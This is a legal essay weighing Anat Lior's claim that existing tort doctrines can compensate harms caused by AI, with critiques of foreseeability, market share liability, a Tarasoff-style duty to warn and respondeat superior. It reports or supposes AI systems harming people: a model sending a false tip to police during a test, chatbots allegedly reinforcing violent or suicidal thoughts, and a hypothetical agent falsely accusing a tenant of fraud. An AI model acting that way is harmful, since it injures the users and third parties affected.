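# Anat Lior's argument that existing tort law can deal with harms caused by AI

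## Lior's claim and the law it relies on

Tort law lets a person who has suffered a wrongful injury sue for compensation. American judges built most of it case by case, with human defendants in mind. The spread of AI has raised the question of whether it still works when a machine causes harm through behaviour that nobody chose in detail. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that it does. In *Holding AI Accountable*, an essay for the University of Chicago Law Review Online, Lior (2024) describes tort doctrines as "inherently flexible". She says they handled harms from factories, automobiles, aeroplanes and the internet without being reinvented, and she sees no evidence that AI will be different.

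Lior accepts that courts may have to adjust particular rules, such as the standard of care. She says that ordinary negligence, the main basis for tort claims, is extremely difficult to apply to AI at present. She even allows that courts may one day invent something new, including legal personhood for AI. She objects to discarding existing tort law and starting again. Given these concessions, an opponent can fairly ask what would count as tort law failing, and Lior gives no test for this.

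Lior also made a simpler argument in an interview with the trade journalist Emily Douglas, published in 2026 as *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, saying that tort law is "the only thing we actually have given the lack of regulation". That would be true even if tort law handled AI harms badly, so it doesn't show that tort law is flexible enough to deal with them.

Lior earned her master's and doctoral degrees in law at Yale, with a dissertation on AI liability and liability insurance, according to Drexel University's *Anat Lior, JSD*. She also consults for Relm Insurance, a relevant interest because she expects insurers to help make AI safer.

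Lior first wrote about the question in a 2020 article in the Mitchell Hamline Law Review, where she treated AI systems as agents and held that a human or corporate principal must answer for what they do. Articles on insurance followed in law journals at Harvard, Yale and Connecticut. In July 2024 she published a short version of the general argument, *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, on an Oxford law blog, and the Chicago essay came out that November. Since then she has mostly written for a wider public. In April, Lior (2026) proposed in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that AI firms should have a duty to protect or warn, and in October she wrote a column about an AI model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test.

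### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a restaurant delivers meals by sidewalk robot. One company trained the AI model that steers the robot, another built the robot, and the restaurant operates it. The robot swerves for no visible reason, hits a cyclist and breaks her leg.

If she sues for negligence, she must prove five things. The first is that the defendant owed her a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt for someone who sends a moving machine out among the public. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, perhaps by skipping a test or ignoring earlier swerves. The third is that the breach was a factual cause of the injury, meaning that she would not have been hurt without it. The fourth is that the breach was also a proximate cause, meaning that the injury was a foreseeable enough result of the carelessness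 for liability to be fair. The fifth is that she suffered damage, which in this case is her broken leg.

Strict liability does not require proof of breach. The standard example, which Lior also uses, is a tiger's owner, who is liable if the tiger escapes and bites someone, however good the cage was. The cyclist would still have to prove causation and damage, but not that anyone had been careless.

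Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by a defect in their product. The defect may be in manufacture (this one robot left the factory with a loose sensor), in design (every robot of the model misidentifies bicycles at dusk) or in the warnings (nobody told the restaurant to keep the robot off cycle lanes). Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. American lawyers often call the other two kinds strict as well, but in many states a design claim depends on whether the maker passed over a reasonable safer alternative, which is much like a test for negligence.

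Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's tort. Its main form is respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work. If a human courier had ridden carelessly into the cyclist, the restaurant would owe her compensation even if it had chosen and trained the courier well. Lior wants to apply this rule to AI systems, with the person or company with the most control over the system taking the employer's place.

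All four routes face what lawyers call the black-box problem, the difficulty of finding out how an AI system reached a particular output. The robot's logs may show what its cameras recorded and what its motors did. But the model that links the two consists of a vast number of numerical settings that a training process adjusted automatically, and an engineer who inspects them will usually not find a reason for the swerve. Lior notes that companies often plead that they cannot know how the algorithm arrived at a harmful decision. In her view, this opacity interferes with foreseeability, which she treats as an element of negligence, product liability and strict liability.

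Nobody doubts that the robot hit the cyclist, but the black box hides why. This matters most when her claim depends on someone's fault, because she must then show that a particular omitted step, such as the skipped test, would have exposed the problem and prevented the collision. With several companies behind one robot, she may also be unable to say which of them omitted it.

### The rival positions

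The best case against Lior is Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, published in the University of Illinois Law Review in 2020, four years before her essay. He argues that existing law cannot cope with AI because the purpose of AI is to act in ways its designers did not work out beforehand. If they could foresee and program every choice, they would not need AI. Tort law normally requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, but a sufficiently capable learning machine might cause almost any type of harm. In his view, courts must therefore either find many of these harms unforeseeable, which leaves the victims with nothing, or declare everything foreseeable, in which case foreseeability no longer separates the risks a defendant could have avoided from those it could not.

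Rachum-Twaig's second objection concerns agency. Tort law holds people liable for their own conduct, and for other people's conduct only in special relationships such as employment. For this purpose, American law counts someone as an employee only if the principal can direct how the work is done. Rachum-Twaig doubts that anyone controls behaviour they can neither predict nor explain, and he expects that in many cases no human will qualify as the principal.

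He also finds the general regimes inadequate. Courts will struggle to set the right level of care for negligence because the technology keeps changing. He thinks strict liability burdens manufacturers who are not necessarily better placed than others to assess or prevent the risks. Compulsory no-fault insurance fails because premiums are hard to set. And product liability generally covers only bodily injury and property damage, while an AI assistant can leak medical secrets or lose its owner's savings.

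He is concerned, however, with only one end of a spectrum. He defines AI in the article as a program whose actions are inherently unexplainable or unforeseeable, and concedes that this may not describe the systems of his day. He says that a self-driving car that runs a red light for no discoverable reason still causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and that a diner that serves drinks by robot may well count as the robot's principal. So the injured cyclist could probably recover under existing law. The false police tip of 2026 is closer to what worried him. His remedy is also less radical than his diagnosis. He would add a few fixed duties (to monitor the system, to build in an emergency brake, to keep supplying support and patches) and presume negligence against anyone who failed to meet them. A defendant who complied would be immune from some claims, such as product liability, and the victim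 would have to prove negligence in the usual way. Lior could accept much of this as an adjustment to existing tort law. They disagree mainly about how often the foreseeability test will fail, and whether a court can fix that by describing the risk in general terms, as she proposes.

Those who think existing law is sufficient disagree about which part of it should govern harms caused by AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for the liability of companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. But courts would have to extend negligence law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan recommends widening the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He also wants negligence law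 to adopt product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without direct proof of what went wrong inside it.

Others would treat AI as a product. This view gained some support in May 2025, when a federal court in Florida let most of a suit over a child's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the court found that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the chatbot was a product. The ruling decided only that the claim could proceed. Mealey's, a legal news service, reports that the company was in bankruptcy by October 2026, so how much a claimant collects from it no longer depends only on the strength of the claim.

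Lior advocates strict liability for the present, though she admits this is "not popular right now". She expects negligence to take over once people understand the technology and its safeguards better. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey reject the search for a single regime. Their February 2026 paper (abstract in Private Law Theory's *Abraham and Sharkey, ‘Untangling AI Liability’*) assigns different uses of AI and different harms to negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation.

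The remaining proposal is to make the AI system itself a legal person, able to own property and be sued. Lior opposes this for now. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also reject personhood, along with the opposite view of AI as a mere tool, in a paper that Legal Theory Blog introduces in *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026).

### Where the law stands in late 2026

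Lior explained in December 2025 in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* that most AI tort disputes settle before a judge rules on them, so courts have reached no consensus on which of these regimes applies or who should ultimately pay. The lawyer Elizabeth Och observes that plaintiffs are turning to negligence, which is familiar to judges and available almost everywhere. Legislation may still supersede all of these regimes. Around the start of October 2026, several US senators of both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that people misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

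The broadest evidence on what courts do comes from *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), a University of Washington study. It found that courts had relied mainly on existing legal doctrines and had made little new law specific to AI. Douglas cites it as a sign that the courts may already be doing what Lior recommends. The researchers searched the US government's public archive of federal court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept the 727 opinions in which either term appeared in the first ten pages. One author read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559, dated from 2006 to 2026. The team developed seven categories of dispute by hand, used the language model GPT-5 to sort the remaining opinions, and checked a random 50, with high agreement.

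The numbers support her claim less than that suggests. Only 38 of the 559 opinions, about 7 per cent, fall under "harmful conduct", the category for tort and similar claims, and these vary widely. One concerns a railway that allegedly relied on automated track monitoring in place of physical safety measures such as fences, and another a company that complained of not being paid for its AI service. The largest groups are 217 opinions about the use of AI in litigation itself, typically a party's AI-generated filings, and 135 about intellectual property. (Percentages in the paper's summary table instead imply 127 opinions on litigation and 469 in total, but the count of 38 is the same either way.) The sample excludes state courts, where people bring many injury claims, and cases that settled without an opinion.

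The use of old rules also doesn't show that they work well. Yu and Hutson conclude nearly the opposite, that "piecemeal" governance leaves some harms without a remedy. They compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents and found that 261 incidents, about a quarter of the total, fell in a class covering safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems. That class had no clear counterpart among the court categories, though the comparison is rough because a single coder matched the two sets of categories. A flexible doctrine of causation also doesn't help the many plaintiffs whose suits end before a judge considers the harm, because they lack standing, have agreed to arbitration, or are suing a platform that has statutory immunity for what its users post.

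The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the common law often guide US courts, is working out how existing tort law should apply to AI. Its governing council approved the project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024. The project aims to produce principles, grounded in existing tort doctrine, for assigning responsibility for harm from AI. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting with Ramakrishnan, and the advisers include judges, plaintiffs' lawyers and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project covers only bodily injury and property damage. The Institute is writing principles rather than one of its usual restatements because there was too little case law to restate. The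 project is still at an early stage, and the Institute scheduled a meeting of advisers and interested members for 30 October 2026 to discuss a preliminary draft.

Geistfeld describes the task much as Lior might. He said in a podcast interview that the drafters are asking "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *Today’s Podcast Episode* (2026). Lior may agree less with the project on which liability regime to choose. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, and an article that The ALI Adviser features beside the project argues that the usual case for strict liability overlooks how much more expensive it would become to compensate victims through insurance. Such posts do not commit the Institute, which could still favour any regime.

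## Proving foreseeability and causation when an AI system is opaque

Under any liability regime the courts adopt, an injured person will still have to prove causation. Lior says legal scholars writing about AI have largely avoided the subject because it is so hard to decide whether an AI system caused a given accident. She has suggested three ways of dealing with the black-box problem. In the 2024 essay, she suggested that courts can describe the foreseeable risk in general terms, and that they can divide damages among AI makers when nobody can tell whose system caused the harm. In 2026 she added a duty to protect or warn for companies that already know a user may be dangerous.

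### Foreseeing a type of harm

Lior sorts AI risks into misuse, where the system works as planned but its human creators have malicious intentions; capability failure, where the system malfunctions; and misalignment, where it pursues goals other than those humans gave it. She thinks misuse falls under intentional torts or negligence and should not be difficult to prove, and that the damage from a malfunction is usually foreseeable. Misalignment is a harder case. Experts warn about it every day, so it is foreseeable that some system will become misaligned, but hardly anyone can predict how.

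Misuse and malfunction are harder cases than Lior suggests. Her definition of misuse covers malicious creators, but when a customer misuses a chatbot, the customer is clearly at fault and it is harder to say whether the company is too. With an opaque system, it may be impossible to tell a malfunction from misalignment. The delivery robot that hit the cyclist may have had a bad sensor, or its training may have led it to prioritize punctuality over staying out of the cycle lane. The swerve looks the same from outside in both cases, so the cyclist's lawyer needs an argument that also works for misalignment.

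Lior's argument depends on how a court describes what happened. Suppose sunlight bouncing off a parked van caused the robot's model to classify the cycle lane as pavement. Nobody foresaw that, but anyone who sends a heavy machine out among the public can foresee that it may run into somebody, and this is enough for proximate cause. Jurors need not find the exact sequence of events foreseeable if the harm came from a general type of risk that a reasonable person would have guarded against. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, leaves the matter to their "judgment and common sense". Lior wants them to use a general description whenever misalignment may be involved. She thinks this is fair because AI companies know that misalignment is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. She also thinks deterrence requires it, since companies could otherwise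 plead misalignment and escape liability altogether.

But if we describe the risk one step more generally, as AI misbehaving, then everyone has foreseen it and every harm passes the test. Lior comes close to this when she argues that catastrophic risks from AI are foreseeable. She cites the paperclip thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible ends up mining the Earth itself for material. Perhaps such risks are foreseeable, but a company can't tell from so broad a prediction which precaution to take, and relying on it leaves Lior with the second half of Rachum-Twaig's dilemma.

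Tort law has a better stopping point, and Lior's argument would be stronger if she relied on it. Under the Restatement, a defendant is liable for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the stock example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe, even though anyone could foresee that a child might drop something heavy. Similarly, if the restaurant was careless because it ignored earlier swerves, a collision falls within the risk, whatever set off the swerve. A leak of the robot's street footage falls outside that risk, so foreseeability still excludes some harms.

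Lior similarly says that because people use specialised AI systems for particular purposes, specialists in a field such as healthcare can say what harms to expect, even if they can't explain the model. A model that looks for tumours, for example, will sometimes miss one. This helps much less with a general-purpose model that has access to the internet. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was foreseeable if we describe the risk as such a model sending false information to strangers, but much less so if we describe it as the model interfering in a murder investigation. Neither description is obviously wrong, and we can't choose between them by common sense.

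By August 2026, Lior herself sounded less sure. Douglas, a journalist who interviewed her, wrote in effect that with AI nothing is foreseeable and yet everything is. Lior's own comments were similar. If people cannot foresee what will go wrong with AI, she said, "the basic notion of using tort liability is disrupted", and "We just don't know where to cross the line." This is consistent with her 2024 essay if AI harms are foreseeable in outline but not in detail. But in 2024 she treated the freedom to choose between outline and detail as a reason why proximate cause needs no adjustment, whereas in the interview she treated the lack of a clear line as part of the problem. A doctrine this flexible lets one jury compensate a victim and another refuse on the same facts.

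A very general description of the foreseeable risk matters more under strict liability than under negligence. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must still prove that someone was careless. Under the strict liability that Lior prefers for now, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove this, and proximate cause is one of the few remaining limits on liability. If any misbehaviour by an AI system counts as foreseeable, its maker pays for nearly all the harm the system causes.

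### Dividing the bill among unidentified makers

However broadly a court describes the risk, a victim who can't identify whose AI hurt her will fail on factual causation. Lior proposes market share liability, which the California Supreme Court established in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and years later some of the women's daughters developed cancer. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, they often couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. Under the ordinary rule, each manufacturer could argue that the pills had probably come from another, and the victim would get nothing. The court allowed a plaintiff who sued the makers of a substantial share of the market to recover damages from each in proportion to its share. A maker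 could avoid liability by proving that it could not have supplied the pills.

Suppose three companies sell the same kind of AI system, with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, and one of their systems causes a loss of $10 million. The victim can't find out whose system it was. The largest company pays $5 million, the next $3 million and the smallest $2 million. If the middle company can show that its system was not involved, it pays nothing. One company caused the whole loss, so the division is wrong in any single case. It is roughly right over many cases if the products are equally dangerous, because a company with half the market will then have caused about half the injuries.

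If the companies' systems are not equally dangerous, dividing liability by market share charges them the wrong amounts. Suppose three companies have market shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the smallest company's system causes this kind of harm four times as often per use as the other two. Weighted for danger, the shares are 50, 30 and 80 out of a total of 160, so the smallest company is responsible for half of all such injuries. It ought to pay $5 million of an average $10 million loss, but it pays $2 million. The largest ought to pay about $3.1 million and pays $5 million. The safer companies subsidise the more dangerous one, which then has less reason to make its system safer.

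This is why courts ask whether products are interchangeable. Lior acknowledges that they have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond DES, and that they look for identical products and injuries that appear long after use. Most courts refused to apply it to asbestos because asbestos products varied so much in how dangerous they were. She thinks AI is a better candidate because a few giant companies dominate the industry, their algorithms are similar, and some harms will take years to show. Her examples of delayed harm come from AI-assisted gene editing and some uses of facial recognition. She also endorses the moral argument that companies share some responsibility when one of them releases a flawed product, since they learn from one another's products and work to the same safety standards.

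Products built on similar algorithms are not interchangeable, however. Two chatbots built in much the same way can respond very differently to the same distressed user because their makers trained them differently and added different safeguards. Plaintiffs in chatbot lawsuits often rely on these differences. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes one complaint over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which names the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o and alleges that deliberate design choices led it to reinforce violent thoughts. A plaintiff who argues that a particular model was badly designed cannot easily also argue that all models are alike.

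The maker's identity is also usually known. A conversation with a chatbot normally leaves a log under the user's account, whereas the daughters in the DES cases had no pill bottles to identify the manufacturer. Lior also mentions a proposal to charge the makers of a type of driverless car for all its unavoidable accidents. That scheme is more like compulsory insurance than *Sindell*, because the maker's name is on the car. The cyclist, too, knows which companies built and ran the robot, but not which of them was careless. Market share liability can't help her with that, because it divides a loss among makers of the same product and has no formula for dividing one between a model developer, a robot manufacturer and a restaurant.

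The doctrine might help with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical settings so that anyone can run a copy. Lior told Douglas that such models make causation harder to prove. If a stranger's private copy causes harm, there may be no log, and the victim may never learn which model it was. But to apply the doctrine, a court would have to measure market shares for models that people download free and copy at will. It would also have to decide whether a developer with no control over the copy should pay at all.

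Lior also argues in favour of the rule that it would encourage companies to document and track their systems. A company with good records could prove that its system was not the one involved. If enough companies kept such records, victims could usually identify the right defendant and courts would seldom need the rule, so the threat of liability under it may do more good than actual judgments.

### A duty to protect or warn

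The 2026 proposal deals with a different situation, in which the victim knows which company to sue and the company had warning signs. Lior draws it from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient at the university, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians alerted the campus police, who held him briefly, decided he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

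Lior counts 29 states that impose such a duty on therapists, 17 that permit them to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that have no rule. The 17 are weak support for her proposal, since therapists there don't incur liability by staying silent. She also notes that only ten of the states that recognise the duty base it on case law. The others base it on statutes, and a court there that wanted to bind AI companies would probably have to develop a new common-law duty alongside them.

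In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior limits the duty to cases where an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. The company would then have to take reasonable steps, which might include restricting the account or alerting the police or an emergency contact. A court could determine what the company knew and did next from the flags, reviewers' notes, internal messages and employees' testimony, without anyone having to explain why the model produced a particular sentence. These would be negligence claims, although Lior otherwise prefers strict liability for now.

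The shooting at Tumbler Ridge fits this pattern closely. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. It did not tell the police because it judged that her conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting, which was an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The plaintiffs allege that the company's automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities but management chose not to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

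Victims' families filed the first seven suits in San Francisco in April. Thirty more plaintiffs joined them around the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). By then OpenAI faced more than 50 suits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed users or people around them (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). On 21 September, British Columbia sued as well (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*). It too alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

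OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). If the court agrees, the suits may never show whether California would extend *Tarasoff* to an AI company. The latest decision, on 3 December, concerned only secrecy. The judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT on 8 December, apart from narrow redactions and the exchanges about weapons and explosives (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

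The judge also called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a central issue, so these cases are about more than what OpenAI's managers knew. The plaintiffs also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. But a court can read the chatbot's responses in the logs and judge them without knowing how the model produced them.

Factual causation is still hard to prove. The plaintiffs must show that a report to the police would probably have prevented the shooting, which came about eight months after the ban. In *Tarasoff* the police received a warning and released Poddar anyway. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor who is sceptical of such suits, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. Under Lior's duty, causation depends on what police officers would have done rather than on how a model works internally. Courts have long experience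 with questions like that, but a plaintiff can still lose on them.

Her other main example, *Gavalas v. Google*, concerns self-harm. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, took his own life in October 2025. His father sued in March 2026, alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini had drawn him into what he believed was a romance and encouraged him to die so that they could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

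Google has moved to dismiss the case. In its latest reported filing, from July, summarised in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), it argued that nobody can base a tort claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model, and that the First Amendment protects the use of such a tool. A duty to alert someone might partly avoid this argument, since Google's wrong would be doing nothing after the flags, whatever Gemini had said. But Lior admits that in suicide cases there is no obvious equivalent of Tarasoff's family to alert, and suggests that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact.

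Lior raises most of the objections to her proposal herself, including the risk of false positives. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and the people who review flagged chats are not therapists. The number of users makes this worse. If a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, a system that flags 99 of those 100 and only one in a thousand of everyone else will also flag about 100,000 harmless people. If human reviewers then clear 99 per cent of these and miss none of the real cases, the company will still report about ten innocent people for every dangerous one. Lior responds by proposing to require human review and begin with the most serious and credible threats. That lowers the number of mistaken reports, but she doesn't say how many would be acceptable, and she concedes that human oversight has proved fragile in other technologies.

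Surveillance is a related worry. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy who doubts *Tarasoff* itself asks, in *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, whether the same reasoning would oblige cars to report erratic drivers and voice assistants to report suspicious questions. The contributor suggests that legislatures or courts may have to stop existing tort principles from pushing manufacturers to spy on customers. On this view, the problem is that tort law extends too readily to new technology. Lior accepts that a broad duty could lead companies to watch their users and governments to collect what they find. She expects companies with a narrow duty to keep conversations inaccessible unless a system flags them. She also argues that the duty is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because AI companies owe their users less confidentiality. Weak privacy law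 makes it easier for a company to report a user lawfully, but the report is no less harmful to someone who confided in a chatbot and meant no harm.

There is also often no identifiable victim, because many users talk about violence in general rather than naming a target as Poddar did. Lior notes that after *Tarasoff* some courts asked only whether harm was foreseeable, while others required a closer link to a particular victim. She leaves the choice to future courts. The level-of-generality problem therefore applies to the victim as well as to the type of harm.

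The most damaging objection is that if knowledge creates the duty, a company can avoid the duty by not monitoring. Lior replies that courts would probably not accept wilful blindness as an excuse when the danger is so well known. *Tarasoff* supports her, because it covers what a therapist should have determined as well as what the therapist did determine. But as Lior words it, the duty arises only after a flag and a human review, so a company that never assigns anyone to read the flags would have no duty. If courts apply that wording, the duty would cover OpenAI, whose staff allegedly read the conversations and raised the alarm, but Gavalas's father might lose, since Lior mentions 38 flags and no human review of any of them.

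## Who should pay: the people behind the AI, or the AI itself

A duty to protect or warn helps victims only when the company had a warning. If a delivery robot swerves for the first time and breaks a cyclist's leg, nobody had a warning, but the cyclist still needs compensation. For such cases, Lior turns to respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes employers pay for their employees' torts, and treats the AI system as the employee.

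### From employee to AI system

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, starts by calling AI systems judgment-proof, meaning that they own nothing and suing them is pointless. Human employees often can't pay for a serious injury either, and one purpose of respondeat superior is to give the victim a defendant who can. The principal can also buy insurance and can prevent harm by choosing, training and monitoring the system better or by running it less, while the victim can usually do nothing to protect herself. Lior borrows the Yale law professor Jack Balkin's comparison to a rabbi who makes a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and is responsible for any damage it does.

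Employers are liable only for what their employees do in the course of their employment. If a restaurant's courier abandons his round to visit a friend across town and hits someone on the way, lawyers call the trip a frolic, and the restaurant owes nothing. Lior thinks this limit disappears with AI because an AI system, unlike a human employee, has no life outside work. It is at work from the moment someone switches it on until someone switches it off, and its only purposes are the ones its makers gave it. Lior writes in the 2024 essay that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in", so the principal is liable for whatever they do.

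In 2020 Lior compared two tests for identifying the principal. Israel's agency statute focuses on the mission and who sent the agent on it, while American law focuses on who can control the agent. She prefers the American test because an AI system works continuously rather than on separate errands. Under that test, the principal is whoever has the most capacity to affect the system's behaviour through monitoring, supervision and guidance. She thinks legislatures should not name that party in advance, because control shifts. Designers and trainers have most of the control early in a technology's life, and she expects it to move towards owners and operators as use spreads.

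This test is comparative, and somebody always has the most control over such a system, even if it isn't much. Rachum-Twaig's doubt that anyone really controls the system therefore doesn't defeat the test, and the victim always has someone to sue. But if that defendant has little control, it is harder to argue that making it pay is fair, because an employer's power to direct the work is part of the reason for holding it liable for the results.

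### Developer, deployer and user

Suppose a software company builds a rent-collecting AI agent on a large developer's model and sells it to landlords. A landlord tells the agent to recover two months' unpaid rent from a tenant. The agent emails her employer and falsely accuses her of fraud, and she loses her job.

All three parties had some control. The developer trained the model and can retrain it. The software company wrote the agent's standing instructions, connected it to e-mail, let it send messages without approval, and can read the logs. The landlord set the task and could have stopped the agent if he had been watching. Under Lior's test, the software company is the most likely principal because it could most easily have prevented this e-mail. The answer changes if the landlord told the agent to frighten the tenant by any means. It may also change if the developer knew that its model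 produced made-up accusations and did not fix the fault.

Lior does something similar in her own example of a security robot that runs over an infant in a shopping mall's car park. She assumes that the mall owns and operates the robot, and names it as principal. But she adds the designer or programmer if it already knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software. Her stated reason is about control, since only the designer could have made the update, but the designer had that ability whether or not it knew of the malfunction. In a regime that ignores fault, liability shouldn't depend on what the designer knew and failed to do, as it would in a negligence case.

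Where several parties qualify as principals, Lior would hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim can then collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. If one principal can't pay, the others bear that loss instead of the victim. Suppose the tenant's loss is $90,000, and a court assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the software company, 30 per cent to the developer and 10 per cent to the landlord. If neither the software company nor the landlord can pay, the developer pays all $90,000, although its own share is $27,000.

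This deals with the "many hands" problem, Lior's term in her interview with Douglas for the number of people and firms in an AI system's pipeline. It works in cases where market share liability could not, but it is less settled than she suggests. Many states have cut back joint and several liability, and in some of them the tenant could collect only the landlord's and developer's own shares. Some of Lior's authorities also don't apply here. The French and Louisiana provisions she cites make several principals liable to their agent, not to a stranger whom the agent injures. They also concern principals with a common affair, and a developer and a landlord who have never heard of each other don't seem to have one.

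The developer's liability matters most for the future of the argument because the law covers it least. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The control test could close part of that gap, but only if a court decides that the developer had more control than the company that deployed its model, or enough control to share liability.

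### When a machine's conduct counts as a wrong

Respondeat superior passes an employee's liability for a tort on to the employer, so the employee must have committed one. If a human courier rides carefully and a cyclist runs into him, the restaurant owes the cyclist nothing. In one of the decisions Lior quotes in a footnote, the court states that the master's liability is "limited to that of the servant". An AI system cannot commit a tort, because the law imposes no duties on it, so it has no liability to pass on.

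Lior recognizes this difficulty and answers that the principal of an AI system is, strictly speaking, primarily rather than vicariously liable, so the victim need not identify another wrongdoer. The restaurant would therefore have to pay even when its robot did everything a careful courier would have done. The law treats owners of tigers this way, but this goes well beyond an employer's liability for employees, which depends on an employee having done wrong.

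It is also hard to reconcile with her point about insurance. Lior reports that a principal can insure itself against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts. If that were generally true, her argument would leave principals without insurance for those acts. But companies routinely insure against liability for their own negligence, so the distinction probably matters less than she suggests.

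Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) give a better answer in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They note that liability in many areas of law depends on what someone intended. Today's AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, so people who act through them might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin therefore recommend objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of intent. They argue that the program is never the responsible actor and that the law should focus on the people and companies that design, deploy and use it.

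A simple version of such a standard is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The research institute LawAI calls this the "fictive" approach in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* Lior comes close to it in 2024, when she quotes a brief in which two US antitrust authorities said that an algorithm may not do what "would be illegal if done by a real person". She adds that the same logic applies in tort, "assuming liability is established".

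If a human courier is dazzled by low sun but rides on into a cycle lane, he is careless, and the restaurant pays for the cyclist he hits. Under the fictive test, the restaurant also pays if a robot does the same, however well it chose and maintained the robot. If a child leaps in front of a robot that was moving slowly and braked at once, the restaurant doesn't pay, because no careful courier could have done better. A court can decide both cases from video, without an explanation of the model. Lior made the general point in August, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026): "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability."

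The test provides no standard for tasks that no human performs, and it may be too lenient on a robot whose cameras on every side let it avoid collisions that a courier could not. Still, it keeps the structure of respondeat superior, under which an employer's liability depends on whether the employee was careful, regardless of the employer's own care. It is also narrower than the strict liability Lior described to Douglas, which requires only a causal link. Adopting the test would strengthen her claim to be applying existing doctrine.

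In a comment in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, the American Law Institute wrote that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and that programs are, "at present", instrumentalities of the people who use them. Lior points to the words "at present" and argues that the comment should change because technology has moved on since 2006. That is reasonable, and a Restatement does not bind courts in any case. But her central doctrine applies to AI only if courts depart from the leading summary of the law she is relying on.

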